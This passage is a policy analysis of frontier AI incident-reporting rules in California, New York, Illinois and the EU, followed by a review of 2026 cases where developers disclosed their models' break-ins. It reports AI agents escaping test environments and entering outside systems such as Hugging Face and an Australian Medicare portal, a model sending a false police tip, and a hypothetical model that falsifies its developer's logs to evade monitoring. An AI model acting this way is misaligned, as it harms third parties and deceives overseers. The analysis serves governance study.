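Critics say this amounts to licensing without published criteria. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day OpenAI's preview began. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion after the framework was finished.

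Their main fear is favouritism. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a White House that vets models can use its control over a laboratory's revenue to extract concessions. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The Center offers no evidence that this has happened, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

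Read literally, section 3(c) does not contradict the export controls, because it limits only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves Commerce's existing powers. This weakens the Center for American Progress's criticism that there is a "stark contradiction" between the two. The export controls do, however, conflict with what the word "voluntary" led companies to expect.

The word "licensing" may also make the arrangement sound too orderly. Anthropic got its models back without a binding licence, on terms that let Commerce reverse its decision, and OpenAI's "green light" may not be in writing. It is much harder for a company to plan around the goodwill of several offices that have not agreed on who decides than around a strict licensing system whose rules it knows.

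How far the critics are right about de facto licensing depends on what would happen to a developer that refused. If OpenAI had ignored the request in June and launched anyway, export controls from Commerce would have shown that the programme was mandatory, while a lack of consequences would have shown that it was voluntary. No frontier developer is known to have refused, so the strongest evidence for de facto licensing comes from a few weeks in the summer, before the framework existed. Astra's launch provides little evidence for either view.

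The NSA's role raises a separate objection. Its director helps write the benchmark, determines which models count as covered frontier models, and leads an agency that may then examine them. The order could mean that the director only sets the threshold for coverage, but it names nobody else to apply it. An error in the benchmark would affect every designation, yet the officials whom the director must consult have no veto, outsiders cannot check the benchmark because it is classified, and the order provides no appeal.

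Concentrating this decision gives one body the final word in a system with many authorities, but only on whether a model is covered. A developer whose model is not covered gets no protection from Commerce, and one whose model is covered still has to deal with the other authorities. The NSA also gathers intelligence from foreign computers and can use unknown software flaws to do it, so a developer might wonder what the agency will do with a model that is very good at finding such flaws. The best argument for the NSA is its expertise, since few other bodies could judge whether a model's attack would work against a well-defended network. The agency also cannot block a release or fine anyone, so a developer has less to fear from it than from a tester with those powers.

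### What the developers disclosed

OpenAI showed the government its plans, the models' capabilities and the names of its preview partners before it released GPT-5.6. Altman says the company made many changes during its talks with officials, but the public does not know whether its disclosures led to them.

Anthropic made more commitments, and in more detail. It promised to give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with the tests. When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it has committed to investigate, notify officials quickly and let them test its fixes. It will also send officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and join the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the order directed the Treasury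 to form with the NSA and CISA.

In his letter, Lutnick withdrew the export controls on the basis of Anthropic's commitments, including one to report malicious activity. Commerce had in effect made future disclosure a condition of release. It is much less clear how much of this disclosure is new. Anthropic had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, and said that its list combined existing practice with new proposals. OpenAI likewise described its preview as part of its "ongoing engagement", and had had a testing agreement with CAISI since 2024.

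Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to watch for serious ones around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would make minor flaws easier to report, because the developer would not have to argue about their importance each time. Officials may reasonably want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

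Nobody outside these companies has shown that fear of export controls caused any of this. The Center for American Progress writes that it is "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's executives almost certainly knew about the directive, which came two weeks before their own launch, but that doesn't show that they acted because of it. OpenAI's stated reason was that it wanted to reach general release sooner while it worked with the administration on the framework. It may also have wanted to influence rules still in draft, or have had its own worries about the model.

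The Fable 5 case could make developers either more or less willing to disclose flaws in their safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company finds a minor way around its safeguards after launch. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that someone else tells the government and, if that happens, a 50% chance that officials suspend the model, so the overall risk of suspension is 15%. Reporting the flaw is safer only if the company expects officials to suspend fewer than 15% of the models whose developers report such flaws. The harm from a suspension does not affect the choice, because it is the same either way.

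After seeing what Amazon did, the company might double its estimate of the chance that someone else will report, to 60%. Silence would then carry a 30% risk of suspension, and reporting would look better than before. But the company might also conclude that officials suspend models over minor flaws no matter who reports them. If it expected a 50% chance of suspension even after coming forward, silence would still be safer.

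The effect on disclosure depends on whether officials treat companies more gently when they come forward, and some evidence suggests that they do. OpenAI, which told officials its plans in advance, got a request and a 13-day preview. Anthropic, which the administration accused of not taking a warning seriously, got a ban that lasted 18 days. Lutnick's later praise also suggests that cooperation helps. But the two cases differ in other ways. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale, Amazon had reported a specific flaw in it, and Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had also cooperated before the launch by letting the government attack the model's safeguards for weeks.

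The framework may discourage disclosure by companies outside the leading group. People in the industry worry that unbriefed firms will not volunteer for a review they know so little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Nobody has named a firm that stayed away for this reason, and one would be hard to identify because the government does not publish a list of participants.

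## Reporting duties under state and European law

The federal review is voluntary, but reporting is mandatory in California and the European Union, and will be in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. The four regimes differ in what counts as an incident, how quickly the developer must report it and who reads the report. None of them guarantees a lighter penalty for a developer that reports its own incident.

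### Four sets of rules

California's law is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's law is SB 315, officially titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three acts cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties and face fines for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the acts set no penalty if they do not.

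The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the state threshold, and it applies unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Act sets the general duty to report, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details for companies that sign it. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's safety chapter and Meta declined.

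| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition | "Serious incident" that the model caused or may have caused |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
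| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Who else may receive the report | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Any government body | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | National authorities, and some foreign regulators |
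| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of annual worldwide turnover |

The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, but only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also covers actual harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed to that incident by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

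The definition requires actual harm except when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not normally have to tell any of the three states, but it would have to tell the AI Office within five days.

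### What a developer must reveal at launch

The company with weak safeguards four weeks before launch has had no incident, so it owes the states no incident report. But a large developer in California must publish a transparency report by launch day. The report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have similar requirements. The company can remove details to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

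The EU asks developers to disclose more, and to do so earlier. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a signatory to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office a model report before putting the model on the market. The report covers the risks the developer assessed and what it did about them. The AI Office might therefore learn in detail about a flaw that Californian officials could see only as a redacted line on a website.

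Large developers must also send each state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A model can be dangerous inside a company for months before its release, so these summaries may give officials their earliest warning.

But the duty covers only assessments that the developer has made, and because a developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, it has a reason to promise few tests. The EU code is closer to a duty to test. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to an existing one, or safer. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model, which is all the time the company in the example has left.

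### One break-in under four regimes

Suppose that in January 2027 a large developer is testing an update to a model already on sale in the three states and the EU. The model gets out of the test network and breaks into the booking system of a hospital in Dublin. It also writes false entries in the developer's logs, so the monitoring software shows nothing unusual. The hospital has to postpone treatment, and a patient suffers a serious injury. An engineer at the developer discovers what happened at 9 a.m. on a Monday, while the booking system is still down.

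The developer would face these deadlines, assuming the incident meets each definition.

| Time after discovery | Who must hear | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | A suitable emergency authority, probably the Irish police | Imminent risk of death or serious injury, under all three state laws |
| 2 days | EU AI Office | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 72 hours | New York's office, and the Illinois agency and attorney general | Critical safety incident |
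| 5 days | EU AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident |
| 15 days | EU AI Office | Serious harm to a person's health |

The developer could send the AI Office one report about the events instead of three, submitting it by the earliest deadline that applied and adding to it later.

The deadline depends on the wording. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the two-day trigger as a "serious and irreversible" disruption. If the hospital's system came back on Monday afternoon with its records intact, the developer could argue that it had five days to report.

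The state definitions leave more room for argument. None of the three acts defines "loss of control", so the developer might claim that it never lost control because it could have switched the model off at any time. It might also argue that the false log entries came from a test designed to provoke deception. That argument would be weak if the test measured only hacking skills, but stronger if the testers had told the model to avoid detection.

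These details decide whether the states hear anything at all.

| What the model did | State reports | Report to the EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the server without deceiving the developer or injuring anyone | None, unless the damage was catastrophic | Yes, if the breach was serious |
| Also falsified the developer's logs | Yes, if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, if the breach was serious |
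| Also injured a patient | Yes, if the developer had lost control of the model | Yes |

The ordinary break-in from the earlier examples, in which a model enters a stranger's server and does little damage, would therefore fall outside all three state laws, so reporting it to a state would be voluntary.

The reporting periods also start at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but the act does not define "discovering." Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer either decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses the same standard of reasonable belief. The EU code covers harm that the developer reasonably suspects its model caused. A company would therefore have the most freedom in California to finish its investigation before calling anything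 an incident.

An early report can be short. The states require the date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies, and the developer may amend the report later. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU report must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must also send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The EU report is probably the document that another authority or a plaintiff would most want about the hospital incident.

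### How the reports can travel

In Illinois, the developer sends the incident report directly to the attorney general. New York's office must consider sending it to the state's attorney general and may send it to any other government body, which could include another state. California and Illinois can both pass incident reports to the federal government. A report could then reach the export control office, although neither act mentions that office.

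The California and Illinois acts require officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing on the report. New York's act allows officials to consider these risks but does not require it.

The exemptions from public records requests prevent journalists and rivals from getting the reports from the states. The exemptions do not stop an attorney general from using a report against the developer. Nor do they create a privilege in court, so a lawyer for the injured patient could ask the developer for its copy. Once a report reaches the federal government, federal rules on public access apply to it instead of the state's.

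The AI Act's confidentiality rules let the Commission share protected information with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential. An American authority could therefore receive a European report only if it had made such an agreement. The Illinois attorney general would already have the developer's own report of an incident that meets the state definitions, so access to European reports matters more for incidents that fall outside them.

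SB 53 also has an exception for cases where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and the developer. Neither New York nor Illinois has a similar clause. A federal agency could perhaps use such a contract to stop a developer from telling California about a classified test result. It is unclear whether CAISI's testing agreements would fall under the exception.

### When a federal report can replace a state one

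All three states can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of their own reporting rules. State officials first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict. A developer can then declare that it will follow that standard.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating an equivalent federal standard | Optional | Optional | Required |
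| Must the federal standard require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Any duty in the act that it matches |
| Must the developer still send the state a copy? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |

Of the three states, Illinois offers developers the most relief from state requirements when they follow a federal standard, but its conditions are the hardest to meet. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists incident reporting, catastrophic risk reduction and independent audits among the subjects that the federal standard must cover. California and New York would accept a standard that covered only incidents, but developers would still have to send them quarterly summaries on internal use.

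In December 2026, state officials had no obvious federal standard to designate. Executive Order 14409 concerns the review of new models, and its framework was unpublished, so officials could hardly certify it as equivalent to their laws. The Super Intelligence Force's October demand that companies disclose incidents might eventually become a suitable guidance document. To qualify in New York, it would need to be about as strict as the state's 72-hour rule.

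A voluntary federal standard could qualify, since guidance documents count. But once a developer had chosen to follow the standard, breaking it would violate state law, and a large developer could owe a state up to $1 million even though the federal document carried no penalty of its own.

These clauses would save developers some paperwork, which slightly reduces D, the burden of making a report, in the condition for reporting. They would do much less to reduce the penalties that follow from a report. New York would get its copy on the same day as the federal government, so its attorney general could still learn of the incident. The attorney general of any of the three states could still sue over the break-in itself, because each act preserves the remedies in other laws.

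The clauses also recognise only federal standards. New York does not accept a report written for Illinois, and no state accepts one written for the AI Office. A developer could send much the same text to all five offices if its lawyers accepted that the offices might compare versions. Bills in Congress to override state AI laws would remove only the American part of this duplication.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

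Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine developers. Signatories were expected to follow the code for a year before enforcement began.

An incident report could easily lead officials to request more information. After reading about the hospital, they would want to know how the model got out of the test network and whether the developer had assessed that risk. The answers might show that the developer had broken its duty to manage risk. It would then face a fine for that failure as well as for anything it had left out of its report.

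The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this with European data protection law, where notifying officials of a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, it is weaker than leniency, because the Commission can still use the facts in the report to prove a violation.

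Companies do have a reason to sign the code. Those that don't must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, they may also face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about them. Responding to silence with closer scrutiny is a mild form of the suspicion that leads Grossman's apple seller to reveal what is in the box.

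The AI Act also imposes a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine. The European Commission (2025) distinguished the two duties in draft guidance. If the hospital ran such a system on the developer's model, the same failure might lead to reports under both rules.

### California's case for compulsory reporting

Much of the reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) described their approach as "trust but verify". They argued that even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so governments need a system for reporting what goes wrong after release. They did not endorse any particular bill, but the legislature cited the report in SB 53.

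Bommasani and colleagues also wanted the reports to help existing regulators, who might be able to deal with many of the problems without new powers over AI. This makes sense if the aim is to fix problems, but it makes spillover, which discourages developers from reporting, one of the purposes of the system.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the state encourages them to report incidents with less powerful models too. Members of the public can also report incidents, which helps because developers and outsiders have different information. The developer would know what its model had done but might not know that a patient at the hospital in Dublin was hurt, and the hospital might not know that an AI model had caused its system to fail.

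Voluntary reports can also reveal under-reporting. If the hospital told California about the break-in and the developer did not, officials would have a reason to investigate. They are unlikely to receive such a report when the only evidence is in the developer's own logs, as it would be if the model had falsified those logs without breaking into anything.

In those cases the state depends on employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of these incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and must send them monthly updates. The Illinois text on this process is nearly the same as California's, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois version as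 stronger. New York's act does not protect whistleblowers.

Illinois adds annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. The auditor will check whether a large developer has followed its safety framework, which must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents. The auditor can see unredacted documents, so it may find unreported incidents. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make the payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send a copy to the agency and the attorney general.

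### Whether the fines are large enough

In the earlier invented example, an attorney general could obtain $60 million for a break-in. Reporting cost the developer $25 million before counting that penalty, and silence cost an average of $36 million. If the developer reports directly to the attorney general, as it must in Illinois, and gets no leniency, reporting costs $85 million, which is $49 million more than silence.

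A fine for failing to report can close that gap only if it is large. With a 30% chance of being caught, the developer would report only if the fine exceeded about $163 million. Illinois can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation. Adding the maximum first fines in California and New York would bring the total to $3 million, or an expected fine of $0.9 million at the same 30% chance.

A European fine could be large enough to make a developer report. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, and just over a quarter of that would be enough. But the developer might then report only to the AI Office and hope that the attorney general never finds out, which the state fines would do little to prevent.

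The calculation probably understates how often companies will comply. Executives may refuse to break the law even when doing so is profitable, and evidence of concealment would hurt the developer badly in a later lawsuit. In the hospital case, the patient and the police would soon ask questions, so the weak fines matter more for incidents with no victim outside the company.

The New York and Illinois acts take effect in January 2027, so nobody can be fined under them before then. Only decided cases will settle some questions that affect the size of the fines, such as whether a developer that misses the 72-hour deadline and then leaves something important out of its late report has committed one violation or two. Under either act, a second violation could raise the maximum from $1 million to $4 million.

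The states will also be slow to publish figures on incidents. California must publish its first annual summary in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. Each summary will be anonymised and aggregated, and none of the acts requires the state to show how many incidents it learned of from someone other than the developer. Without that number, it would be hard to tell whether a fall in reports meant that there were fewer incidents or that developers were reporting fewer of them.

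## What developers told governments after the 2026 incidents

Official incident figures are still to come, but the 2026 break-ins give some idea of how developers respond when a model gets into someone else's computers. Companies have released enough dates to show how long they took to discover the break-ins and then to tell anyone. They usually first told the organisation whose system the model had entered. The only government bodies known to have been told first were those whose own systems had been entered.

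### Six incidents

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Whom it told first | When the public knew | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI) | July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | House and Senate inquiries; FTC demand for documents |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | The organisations and its testing contractor, 27 July | 30 July | FTC demand for documents |
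| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | Unclear; it told the companies and unnamed authorities | 18 September, after a press report | None known |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, 10 September | Late September | Task force, government review and parliamentary hearing |
| New South Wales government system (OpenAI) | About the start of October | Within 48 hours | The state government | By 6 October | None known |
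| US State Department visa form (Anthropic) | May and August | Not public | The State Department | October | Reporting demand from the Super Intelligence Force |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had already reported the attack to law enforcement, so the first known report to a government came from the victim. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed OpenAI's side from a company presentation. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face a question from what it thought was a separate investigation, and the answer showed that its own models were the attackers. OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day, as The Record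 reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On 28 July OpenAI revealed that the models had also got into accounts on other services, according to a letter to the company from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, alongside a 91-page analysis by the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research.

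OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic's announcement does not mention reporting the incidents to any government.

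Irregular, the security firm involved in Anthropic's tests, had also run Google's. It told all the affected laboratories about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), and Meta has also disclosed a case from Irregular's tests. Google made no public statement until journalists asked in September. It argued that the intrusions had caused no damage, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*. But Google's head of security engineering says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that Google made sure the three companies knew about the intrusions. A spokesperson said Google had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, though the article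 does not specify which ones or when.

An Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, and the State Department processed none of them. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* that the company took more than two months to tell the police.

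### How officials responded

The FTC took the first steps in its inquiry before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to an unnamed person cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. But the companies' disclosures gave the agency more to ask about. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory demands for documents, including some on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* noted that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the same week.

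House members also asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August and got some of them on 31 August, according to *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from what it had released, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information for assessing its models. OpenAI responded to both senators by pointing to its published report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

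In Australia, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. A briefing for ministers on 18 September had called the Medicare breach "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. But by the hearing, the government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make incident reporting compulsory, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

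The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, began by warning companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It described reporting as a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how the government would check compliance. The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology, which ends on 12 February 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches and jailbreaks.

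Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, said it would coordinate with law enforcement agencies, which can punish developers, and named the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*. The SEC has its own interest because OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had unexpectedly interacted with the SEC's website, though without compromising it (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

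The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November and said it would work with the Force's chair, Jay Clayton. The task force's stated targets are foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That might include a developer that lied to customers about a model escaping from a test, though the escape alone would not obviously make the developer a target.

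None of these bodies has publicly promised lighter penalties for companies that report their own incidents, or limits on what officials may do with the reports. Kupor suggested the opposite, saying that the government should be able to check companies' claims and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The Force's warning about delay implies that companies will fare better if they report promptly. But a developer's lawyers cannot predict the consequences of reporting from a hint, especially when the FTC and the states would be free to ignore it.

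### Were developers afraid of several enforcers?

The best evidence for this explanation is how much OpenAI held back after its first announcement. It asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The reviewers spent six days at the company and did not examine when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving, which a prosecutor or plaintiff would want to know.

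A company might set the same limits for other reasons. A full account could help attackers or reveal how OpenAI trains its models, and reviewers with only six days had to limit what they examined. OpenAI also let them publish findings that embarrassed it, and Hawley used those findings in his letter.

Anthropic has come closest to admitting such a fear in writing. In a registration statement for its planned share sale, it warned investors that government bodies might "disproportionately or selectively" target it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. It listed investigations, enforcement actions and licensing restrictions among the risks. It had lost the use of two models to export controls in June, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out that the government could do the same to any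 laboratory's next model. But Anthropic tied the warning to its public positions on AI policy and did not mention incident reports. Companies also list remote risks in these documents so that investors cannot later claim they weren't warned.

Fear of enforcers does not easily explain why the companies disclosed anything, because a public announcement reaches every enforcer at once. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face incident, since the police and outside forensic specialists were already involved, but it had much more choice about Medicare. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI reported it even though the chance of being caught was therefore low and nobody had offered leniency. The earlier model predicts that a company will stay silent under those conditions.

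OpenAI may have thought exposure was more likely than it looks in hindsight. It had begun a very large review of past incidents, which many employees presumably knew about, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Any of them could have gone to the press.

### Did they find out too late?

The dates give slow detection much stronger support. For Anthropic, the first column below counts from the earliest of its three incidents.

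| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling the affected organisation | From discovery to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About a week | Same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three organisations | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days | 6 days |
| Google's three companies | 7 to 13 weeks | Not public | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | About 6 weeks or more |

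Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before it noticed what had happened. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the breach and the email, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of them. That is longer than any incident-reporting deadline under the state and European rules.

Slow detection is also partly a choice. Incidents had been in Anthropic's records since April, but nobody had searched for them. When Anthropic did, it found them in a day. It acknowledged that checking the logs more thoroughly, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI had more warning but missed several signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July its agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had exploited and reported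 it to the software's maker, but did not stop the later attack.

Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for not looking, because it believed that its models had no internet access. A company may also avoid looking because it prefers not to know, as with optional tests. The dates are consistent with both explanations. Searching can also be expensive. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on its review of past incidents, which covers about 50 petabytes of data.

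OpenAI later began monitoring its training runs as they happened. Kwon said this monitoring let the company tell New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

### Did they not know whom to tell?

OpenAI's email about a flaw in the Medicare portal reached Services Australia's inbox for public security tips at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. That afternoon, a minister's adviser asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute, and the agency's head of information security replied that it had not.

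So the government's own staff were also unsure where to send a report about an AI agent, or did not see it as urgent. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's people had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for their technical counterparts. This is believable and explains the choice of inbox, but not why OpenAI took at least 29 days to send the email, since the tip address was public all along and OpenAI could have asked its team in Australia.

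Kwon gave a different reason for the wait, saying OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. That may be true, but lawyers worried about enforcement would also advise waiting. Kwon said the company had since learned to report even when its information is incomplete.

In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic at least had contacts at CAISI through their testing agreements. Whether they told CAISI about the July discoveries is not public. Kwon said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting because it would set "clear expectations". A company criticized for reporting late has an obvious reason to blame missing rules, though OpenAI was also endorsing a duty that would bind it.

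Better channels might not have made the Medicare breach public sooner. Once Australian officials knew about it, they worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. The agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents under a new policy of reporting some cases publicly within six business days and others within 12.

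### Two comparisons

Anthropic and Google are the closest to a controlled comparison. They used the same contractor, learned of their incidents in late July, and answer to the same American enforcers. Anthropic published within six days, while Google waited until the press asked. If fear of the government were the main influence, one would expect Google to have published first, because Anthropic had a Pentagon ban and a recent run-in with the export control office. But other differences may also explain the timing. Google said its model had stopped by itself each time, so it had less to disclose, and Anthropic markets itself partly on its openness about safety.

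The other comparison is between OpenAI's two Australian reports. The company took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after discovering it, and no more than two days to report the one in New South Wales. The enforcers were much the same, so something else must have caused the improvement. Between the two reports, OpenAI had installed better monitoring, decided to report before it had all the facts, learned which officials to contact and received a great deal of bad publicity. Its chief strategy officer was also about to face a parliamentary committee. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed.

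Neither comparison measures the effect of overlap itself, because every large American laboratory faces roughly the same enforcers. Measuring it would require similar developers that answered to only one. The known cases are also a poor sample. Detailed dates are public for only a few of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has notified, and an incident that a developer successfully hid would not appear at all.

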